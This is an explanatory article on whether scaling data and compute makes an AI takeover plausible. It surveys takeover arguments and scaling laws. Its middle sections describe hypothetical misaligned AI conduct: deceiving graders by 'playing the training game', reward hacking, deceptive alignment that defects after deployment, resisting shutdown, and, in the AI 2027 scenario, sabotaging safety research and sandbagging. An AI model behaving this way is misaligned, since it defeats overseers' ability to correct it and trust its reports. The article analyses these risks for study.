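# Whether scaling data and compute makes an AI takeover plausible

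## What do "AI takeover" and "scaling" mean in this debate?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems irreversibly gain control over humanity's future, against human wishes. The idea predates AI and appears in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and in which manufactured workers revolt. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry in the early decades of computing.

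Whether AI could take over has become a practical question because of how companies now build it. They make models larger, train them on more data and use more computing power, and the models become more capable. Researchers call this scaling. Some of them argue that systems scaled far enough could take control from humanity. Critics reply either that this argument rests on confusions about intelligence, goals and power, or that scaling will never produce a system capable of taking control.

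### What counts as a takeover

Policy documents mostly use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The worst outcomes it lists are the marginalisation and the extinction of humanity, so a takeover would not necessarily kill anyone.

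*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collected definitions of loss of control from governance frameworks and research papers and found them too diverse to yield a common one. Some refer to human control and others to human oversight. Some mention superhuman systems, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The *Playbook* grades cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises the scale: "deviation" does little harm and is easy to interrupt; "bounded" loss of control does great harm that people can still interrupt; and "strict" loss of control does great harm that persists. An AI takeover would be a strict loss of control.

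Accidents differ from a takeover because the system doesn't gain power over anybody. A chatbot that invents a source, or a coding tool that produces faulty software, fails at its task, and its operators can switch it off. In misuse, a person directs the system and gains any power that results. Misuse could still end in a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for someone deliberately building or instructing a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that humans ought to have less control.

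Of the related ideas, gradual loss of influence is the hardest to distinguish from takeover. Under competitive pressure, or out of trust, people might hand one decision after another to AI until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Researchers call this passive loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) stresses that people can lose control in this way without any AI gaining it. The result might be as permanent as a takeover, but it doesn't require a system with goals of its own, so most criticisms of takeover arguments don't rule it out.

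In an AI takeover, as the term is used here, AI systems actively work against human oversight. Uuk and colleagues call the unintended version "loss of control from power-seeking AI". A power-seeking system, in their sense, acquires resources, preserves itself and resists interference because doing so helps it pursue its other goals.

### How developers make a model, and what they scale

A current AI model gets its abilities through training, rather than from a programmer writing them by hand. The model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The model's size is the number of weights it has. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, though people in the field also use the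 word for the chips.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather and filter an enormous body of text, images and other material, and the model learns to predict it piece by piece. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that is shown the words "I really like" and assigns a probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". The error on this word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.69 if the model gave "chocolate" a probability of one half, about 2.30 if it gave one tenth, and zero if it was certain. The average error over the whole test text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

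Data, model size and compute all grow at this stage. A leading training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose figures stop at the end of 2025, reports that training compute for the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards the resulting predictor as the source of the intelligence that later techniques mostly harness.

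A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out instructions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes the scores reflect the preferences of human raters. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring by checking the answer or running the code. Many models trained this way write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. At this stage, developers scale the number and difficulty of the tasks and the compute used for training on them, but not the size of the model.

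This second stage has become an important source of progress. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's published figures as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, and that pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked at reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does even roughly, a stall in pretraining would slow scaling in the wider sense without ending it.

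The last step turns the model into an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human supervision. Developers surround the model with software that gives it a memory, a web browser and the means to run programs. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task is done or abandoned. The weights can stay fixed throughout, while the compute used at run time grows with longer chains of thought, more steps and more copies working in parallel. Turning a model into an agent matters a great deal to the takeover debate because an agent, unlike a program that only predicts text, can move money or copy files if somebody has given it the access.

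"Scaling data" once meant collecting more text from the internet, but that supply is finite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that there are roughly ten trillion tokens of high-quality public text (a token is a word or piece of a word) and says the largest training sets were already approaching that limit. Video and sensor readings offer far more tokens, though each token carries less meaning. Developers also have models produce their own training material, such as worked solutions to problems, and keep what passes a check.

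A growing part of the data is now practice material that somebody has to build. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese account of the industry, describes suppliers moving from labelling pictures and text to constructing tasks, "environments" in which an agent can act, and verifiers that score what it does. A record of one user's actions in an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a complete record of a piece of work for about 10,000. The American data company Mercor bought Deeptune to build such environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Its competitor micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in twelve months on companies' internal data (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*). The claim that AI is running out of data is therefore close to true for good web text. Whether it holds for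 everything a model could learn from depends on how many tasks people or machines can construct and score, and a proof is much easier to score than a long-range plan.

### The four links in a takeover argument

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compresses the case for worry into a few lines. AI systems come to outsmart people, many of them act towards goals, and if those goals conflict with human interests the systems may prefer a world that they control. They could also fake good behaviour during training and gain power later. Spelled out, any argument of this type needs four things to be true:

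1. AI systems become capable enough to take control.
2. They pursue goals that people did not intend.
3. They can gain decisive power, meaning enough that the rest of humanity could not undo the result.
4. People fail to correct them in time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists long-range planning, deception, persuasion, evasion of monitoring and self-copying as capabilities an AI might need to take over, and adds that experts disagree on the combination required. Much of the debate instead uses the shorthand "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly by performance at most economically valuable work. Forecasts depend heavily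 on the wording. In one survey of AI researchers cited in the RAND report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. A takeover might require less than AGI if skill at hacking and persuasion were enough, or much more if the system had to outwit everyone who resisted it.

The second link is called misalignment, and it requires no malice. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned to pursue the wrong thing competently, and nothing in its earlier behavior would have revealed this.

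An AI system's power depends heavily on what people connect it to. An agent that manages cloud servers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both. Anyone arguing that a takeover is plausible must therefore explain how a system would get from the access its operators granted to power that nobody can take back.

Correction is a separate link because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, sufficient safety measures might contain a misaligned system. Developers can test a model, monitor it, retrain it or shut it down. The fourth link holds only if these measures fail, perhaps because the system conceals its behaviour or because a company under competitive pressure has skimped on them.

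The argument needs all four links to hold, so someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance. But the links also affect one another. Scaling most directly increases capability, which would also help a system gain power and escape correction. Its effect on goals is less obvious. A more capable model may better understand what people intend, or it may find more ways to earn its reward without doing what they intend.

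### Two ways to object

A critic can make a conceptual objection to any of these links, arguing that it misuses an idea such as intelligence, goal or power, however large the system is. A critic can also make a scaling objection, accepting that the link makes sense but denying that more data and compute will bring it about. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) surveys AGI research rather than takeover, but it contains an example of each objection that bears on the first link.

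Bennett argues that intelligence is not a property of software alone. If the software is *f*₁, the hardware that runs it is *f*₂ and the surrounding world is *f*₃, then the outcome is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), and a change in the hardware or the world can turn success into failure even if the software stays the same. On this view, it is a mistake to call a model by itself intelligent enough to seize control, even with a thousand times more compute. A defender of the takeover argument can reply that this model, running on these machines with these tools, would succeed in the world as it is. That answers the objection without new measurements, but the defender then has a more specific claim to support.

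The same paper's objection to scaling is that performance gains shrink as models grow, and that models need too many examples to cope with anything new. Bennett grants that scale may work eventually, but thinks that claim depends entirely on the word "eventually". This objection is a forecast, so evidence can count against it. Bennett was writing in 2025, with GPT-4 as the example. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That counts against a general slowdown in progress. It doesn't show how much each additional unit of compute lowers the loss, because OpenAI plotted the loss against time, and Raschka would still like to see it plotted against training compute.

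## How do the main arguments for takeover run?

The main arguments for takeover reach similar conclusions from different starting points. The oldest predate modern language models and concern intelligent machines in general. Two arguments from 2022 start with how companies train models now. A scenario from 2025 extrapolates the growth of computing power and describes events month by month. The starting point determines how much a critic of scaling can refute. If today's methods stop producing more capable systems, the first premise of any argument built on those methods is false, but the general arguments would still apply to very capable machines built later.

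### The classical argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and the book *Superintelligence* (2014), developed the classical argument. Its premises are roughly these:

1. People will eventually build a machine that far surpasses them at reasoning and planning.
2. A machine could be that intelligent and have almost any goal.
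3. It is hard to give a machine a goal that stays good when the machine pursues it with great skill, so its goal may well differ from what people want.
4. Almost any goal gives the machine reason to survive, gather resources and prevent interference.
5. A machine far enough ahead of everyone else could do all this at humanity's expense, and nobody could stop it.

The case for the first premise draws on the physical limits of the brain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) repeats Bostrom's comparison of brains and computers. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run two billion cycles in that time, and light carries signals about a million times faster than nerves do. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. These differences suggest that intelligence above the human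 level is possible, but they don't show how to build it.

Bostrom called the second premise the orthogonality thesis. In Carlsmith's example, a program whose goal is to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more capable. But the thesis only concerns what is possible in principle. In practice, intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. The thesis therefore means we can't assume that a capable machine will have good goals, but it doesn't predict that any machine will have bad ones. The third premise makes that prediction, and the classical writers supported it mainly with thought experiments, such as Bostrom's machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because it was told to make as many as possible.

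The fourth premise is instrumental convergence. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off, because a robot that is off wins no games. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) add the examples of earning money, manipulating or allying with other agents, and stopping anyone from changing the machine's goals. They also note that a robot whose only goal is to fetch a coffee needs to survive only until it has done so, so the worry applies mainly to goals that reach far into the future or across the world. Researchers have proved versions of instrumental convergence for idealised agents, but critics dispute how closely real systems resemble those agents.

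People often support the classical argument with an analogy. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, apparently because humans are more intelligent, not stronger, so people should hesitate before building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, while developers can control many aspects of how they build an AI system.

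The five premises don't depend on how the machine is made. Bostrom, for example, considered scanning a human brain and running it as software. Compute appears in the premises as one possible source of superhuman intelligence and as a resource the machine would try to acquire. Training data has no role in them. If scaling stopped tomorrow, the first premise would take longer to come true, but the other four would be no more or less plausible.

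### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and he wanted an argument specific enough for people to say which part they rejected. He set a deadline of 2070 and gave each premise a probability. His version needs no sudden leap in ability and no single machine that dominates the world. Nor does it require AGI. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

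- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** their model of the world is good enough to work out what would follow from gaining or losing power over people.

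AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game.

Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies them as the argument proceeds.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
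| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
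| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. If the first five premises were true, an AI takeover would already have happened. The sixth is a value judgement, which someone could reject if they expected the AI systems to create a good future themselves.

Carlsmith's doubts about the third premise are mostly practical. A system needs to be safe only in the situations it actually meets, and developers can limit its abilities and monitor what it does. Strongly penalising power-seeking during training might greatly reduce it. However, current training selects systems for how they behave on measurable tests and gives developers no direct control over the systems' objectives. A system that looks safe might be pretending, although Carlsmith regards this as a fairly specific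 behaviour that people will be looking for.

He expects a good number of smaller incidents before anything on the scale of the fourth premise, so that premise can only be true if people respond to them badly. The step to the fifth premise is larger still, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less than the loss of human control everywhere.

Data and compute bear directly only on the first premise. Carlsmith based his 65% estimate for that premise partly on a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain as an anchor and extrapolated scaling trends. Her model gave more than a 65% chance of AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution by 2070. A critic of scaling who puts the first premise at 10% and keeps Carlsmith's other estimates gets a final figure of 0.8%. Someone certain that APS systems are coming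 gets only 7.9%, because the later premises still have to hold.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even with the first two premises at 100%, his original numbers for the other four multiply to 9.9%, so greater confidence in AI progress could not have produced the increase by itself. He must also have become more worried about alignment or correction, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out. Faster progress could have contributed indirectly by leaving less time to solve those problems.

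The exact figure deserves little weight, as Carlsmith says. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Multiplying many premises can also make the result too low, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to his own numbers by then. More generally, he was wary because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

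### Deception as a product of training

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's premises as claims that researchers could check against evidence. It replaced his "strategic awareness" with "situational awareness", meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. This ability is central to two arguments from 2022 that try to explain how ordinary training could produce a system that deceives its developers.

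In July 2022 Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold:

- AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can and do not stop before the models could defeat humanity.
- A method she calls "human feedback on diverse tasks" scales far. Companies pretrain a model and then use reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, with rewards that depend largely on human judgement. Bigger models and harder tasks are then enough to produce a system that can advance science by itself.
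- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic precautions against a takeover.

Cotra calls the scaling assumption plausible but does not defend it, and she adopts the other two to show readers what precautions would have to prevent. She does not claim that all three are true. She then follows an imaginary company, Magma, as it trains a model called Alex. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people using a computer. Magma then rewards it for solving mathematical puzzles, writing software, winning games and giving business advice. These techniques already existed, and Cotra says a team with a large enough network, enough compute and the money to pay people to create and grade the tasks could have started at once.

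Such training would give Alex a good understanding of the world, including the fact that it was a model in training and the mistakes its human graders tended to make. Whenever the graders believed something false or overlooked a harm, Alex would score higher by giving them what they wanted to see. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, it would have scored higher by hiding any evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

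Magma could respond with more careful graders, or by inventing opportunities to cheat and penalising Alex for taking them. Cotra thinks Alex would adapt by learning what the new graders missed and how to judge whether an opportunity was a test. Plain honesty could score as well as the strategic approach only if training never contained a deception that would raise Alex's score and that Alex could recognise. Even then the two would tie, so the scores would not favour honesty.

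So far, the harm is limited to flattery and white lies. It grows when Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research. The copies speed up technological progress, which leads to more and better copies, and people soon understand so little of the work that they can grade only crude results such as profits. At that point, Alex could get more reward by seizing control of its rewards than by pleasing anyone. Control would also help if it wanted something other than reward. If Magma caught a failed attempt and penalised it, Alex might learn to wait for a better chance.

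Cotra's argument is weakest where it moves from an incentive to a disposition. Training may reward some deception, but it does not follow that the model becomes a general strategist that keeps looking for more chances to deceive. Some people told her that honesty or obedience might be a simpler habit for training to find, and that a model might keep it even if it earned somewhat less reward. She was unconvinced, because she thought it risky to rely on training being powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist but too weak to find a strategy that consistently earns more reward. That is a reason for caution, but not evidence about what real models learn. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on *Cold Takes*, the blog that hosts her essay, takes the same position, arguing that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI.

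Ngo and colleagues divide the process into smaller steps and connect each one to experiments. They assume that training works much as Cotra describes, and that better architectures, greater scale and new tasks will make models far more capable than those of 2022.

Ngo and colleagues begin with "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grabbing to the people scoring it. A system with situational awareness could do this only where it expected nobody to notice. It would then learn from penalties which tricks get caught. As early evidence of situational awareness, Ngo and colleagues report that a 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions about topics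 such as its own design and training.

The next step in the argument is that training may give a model unintended goals. Ngo and colleagues say a system has an internal goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes. They expect training to favour whichever goals correlate most reliably with reward. If graders reward convincing answers, for example, a model might learn to be convincing instead of truthful. Many useful tasks also require resources, so a model might come to seek resources for their own sake.

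More data affects this step in two opposite ways. Training on a wider range of tasks should eliminate many accidental links between reward and the wrong goal. But suppose a system plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of each action and one that rates those results. If the ratings are biased, training that improves the predictions makes the system pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Ngo and colleagues therefore think greater capability does not by itself bring better goals.

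The last step in the argument is that training might fail to remove a bad goal. Suppose developers reward action *a*\*, while the system's own goal favours a different action, *a*. A system that considers only the immediate result chooses *a*, gets a low reward, and training changes it. A system that plans further ahead may choose *a*\* throughout training, keep its goal intact and switch to *a* after deployment. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that choosing *a* once during training is worth 1 unit to the system's goal and reaching deployment unchanged is worth 100. The system then does better by complying whenever choosing *a* carries a risk of correction above 1%. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of good goals, because a system with bad goals may behave the same way.

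This logic holds only for a system that has a lasting goal, understands its training and can tell when training is over. Ngo and colleagues say the extent to which existing networks had internal goals was still an open question, and they rely on the prediction that such goals will become much more common. They sketch two possible outcomes, in which AI assistants gradually gain control of companies and other institutions, or AI systems design new weapons and gain access to the factories that could make them.

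### The scenario *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and they made it detailed so that others could check it later. The story depends on four claims: compute keeps growing quickly, the resulting models become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, faster research leads to superhuman systems within months, and these systems have goals that people fail to correct in time.

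GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's public model at the end of 2025 was trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, and the company's new data centres can train one with 10²⁸, 500 times as much as GPT-4. OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research, and by early 2026 it improves its training methods 50% faster than it could without them.

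Data becomes more important in January 2027. OpenBrain has its models generate training material, which it filters for quality. It also pays billions of dollars for people to record themselves carrying out long tasks, and it trains its newest model almost continuously by reinforcement learning. In March, a system called Agent-3 surpasses the best human programmers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best programmers working at thirty times human speed. Yet its research on training methods becomes only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need compute and each extra programmer helps less than the last. The research is ten times as fast by June and fifty times as fast by September. Superintelligence, defined here as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December.

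The account of misalignment resembles those of Cotra and of Ngo and colleagues. Training mostly rewards Agent-4, the September 2027 system, for succeeding at hard tasks, and rewards honesty only where somebody can check it. Agent-4 ends up wanting, roughly, to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It does most of its assigned work, quietly sabotages the safety research that might expose it, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself, all without needing to escape.

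The safety team does find signs of this. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its performance on some safety tasks improves, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. *AI 2027* then has two endings. In one, the United States brings in outside oversight and people keep control. In the other, OpenBrain continues, and the AI wins over the government, waits until there are enough robots to do without people, and kills everyone with a biological weapon. The attack comes in mid-2030, according to a passage quoted in the Des Moines magazine Cityview (2025).

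*AI 2027* tells such a specific story that it is almost certain to be wrong in its details, as its authors expected. They mostly extended existing trends up to the end of 2026, and they describe the later part as much less certain. They thought AI's rise from the level of a good research engineer to superhuman ability at everything could plausibly go about five times faster or slower. One assumption especially important to the ending is that the models stop writing out their reasoning in English and use strings of numbers that people cannot read. The authors say that if the models that automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be far easier to notice and the outlook will be better.

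#### The revised dates

The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not, were somewhat later. One of them, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder. Their forecasts moved later during 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a revision that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

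The forecasts moved earlier again in early 2026. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's own organisation, AI Futures Project, changed his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The change came partly from new models and partly from a higher estimate of how fast AI was progressing to longer programming tasks. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had been more cautious from the start, describes the same shift in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). It says the AI 2027 authors drifted towards its position during 2025, and then Kokotajlo and Lifland moved away again.

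The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and added a simpler method. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's inputs were *u* = 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and *u* = 20 for an automated coder. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the automated coder in the first half of 2028.

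The answer depends heavily on the starting speed-up from AI, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold in April 2026. An experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower limit, the same calculation gives a period of about 44 months, ending around 2030.

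The team also compared the scenario with events and found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. But the scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the team saw no sign of this. A third forecaster on the team was more cautious than the other evidence might suggest, giving a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

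In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland notes that the team's main model assumes data will improve in step with training methods. He expects that modelling data properly would push the dates back somewhat, at least if models cannot rely fully on material that other models generate. The forecasts also now assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. They predict when software will replace programmers, and a takeover would also require the later steps in the argument to happen.

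### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most confident case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They keep most of the classical argument but base its third premise on modern training. Developers train a model by selecting for behaviour that scores well, and they don't understand the weights that result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children but produced people who enjoy ice cream and use contraception. They expect training to produce preferences just as far from its target, and think hardly any such preferences would be best satisfied by a world where humans thrive.

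Yudkowsky and Soares differ from Carlsmith most in how they treat correction. Carlsmith allows for people learning from a series of incidents, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers must get alignment right the first time a system is able to take over. There would be no chance to repair a failure, and lessons from weaker systems may not carry over. They therefore don't estimate the risk by multiplying probabilities. They expect everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, and they want an international halt to the work.

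They also decline to forecast a date or a route. They think the end of a process can be easier to predict than the path to it, as with an ice cube melting in hot water. A flaw in one scenario therefore doesn't refute the argument. But very little short of superintelligence itself could prove it wrong, and readers who doubt the comparison with evolution have few intermediate predictions to check.

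### Which arguments need scaling to continue

If pretraining and reinforcement learning both stopped yielding improvements, *AI 2027* would fail as a forecast. Cotra's conditional claim could still be true, but nobody would be on course to meet its condition. Ngo and colleagues' argument would hold up slightly better, because they expect a similar analysis to apply to several related training methods. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would be less urgent but otherwise little affected, since it requires only that some future method grow a system instead of designing it.

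Continued scaling would support only the part of each argument that concerns capability. All of the arguments need reasons beyond compute to conclude that a system will have the wrong goals and that people will fail to stop it.

| Argument | Does it need today's methods to keep scaling? | Where data or compute enters |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro and Bostrom | No. Very capable AI can arrive by any route. | Compute is one possible route, and a resource the machine would seek. Data has no role. |
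| Carlsmith | No, but scaling trends support his 65% for the first premise. | Directly at the first premise only. |
| Cotra | Yes. This is one of her three assumptions. | Larger models, and more, harder and more varied tasks for people to grade. |
| Ngo and colleagues | Largely. Pretraining and reinforcement learning must lead to AGI, perhaps with better architectures. | Scale and new tasks increase capability. Varied data removes some wrong goals but not all. |
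| *AI 2027* | Yes, at least until AI systems do most of the research. | Compute for training and experiments, model-generated data and recordings of human work. |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No. A new method would do, if developers still grew systems they did not understand. | Compute makes superintelligence easier to reach, but the argument sets no amount. |

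## What have more data and more compute delivered?

More data and compute have lowered the prediction error of language models. Researchers could forecast this decline fairly well until early 2026, when the error began falling unexpectedly fast. The models' abilities have grown less predictably, and a large part of that growth came from reinforcement learning, which barely changes the error.

### The scaling law

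In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, showed that pretraining loss falls smoothly as developers increase model size, data and compute. The best-known version of the law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

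L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated.

- **E** is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. Many words could reasonably follow "I really like", and no amount of training reveals which one a particular writer chose.
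- **A/N^a** is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights.
- **B/D^b** is the extra loss from having seen a limited amount of text.

The last two terms shrink as N and D grow, but slowly, because the exponents a and b are well below 1. Compute enters the formula through N and D. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or 6ND in total, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text.

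Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937.

If DeepMind had doubled the text and kept the model the same size, the data term would have shrunk by a factor of 2^0.28, or about 1.21, from 0.163 to 0.134. The total loss would have fallen to 1.908, a 1.5% improvement for twice the compute. Halving the data term would take about twelve times as much text.

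These constants were somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues recovered the data points from one of DeepMind's charts and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Their own fit gave E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, doubling the data helps even less.

| Weights | Tokens | Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
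|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2 | 1.908 | 1.957 |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2 | 1.919 | 1.956 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.890 | 1.940 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 |

DeepMind's practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per weight still holds after the correction. It fits the corrected constants better than the original ones, which implied training on several times as much text.

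The table shows diminishing returns in loss, but a small change in loss can go with a noticeable change in ability. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many weights as Chinchilla and used about the same compute, but trained on only 300 billion tokens. The 2022 formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.993, which is 0.056 above Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%. The scaling law doesn't provide a way to convert a difference in loss into a difference in exam scores.

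Under the scaling law, if compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall by less each year. For example, if a developer starts from Chinchilla, multiplies compute by five every year and splits the increase evenly between weights and tokens, the 2022 constants give a fall in loss of 0.053 in the first year and 0.042 in the second. Each later fall is about four-fifths of the one before.

### The loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

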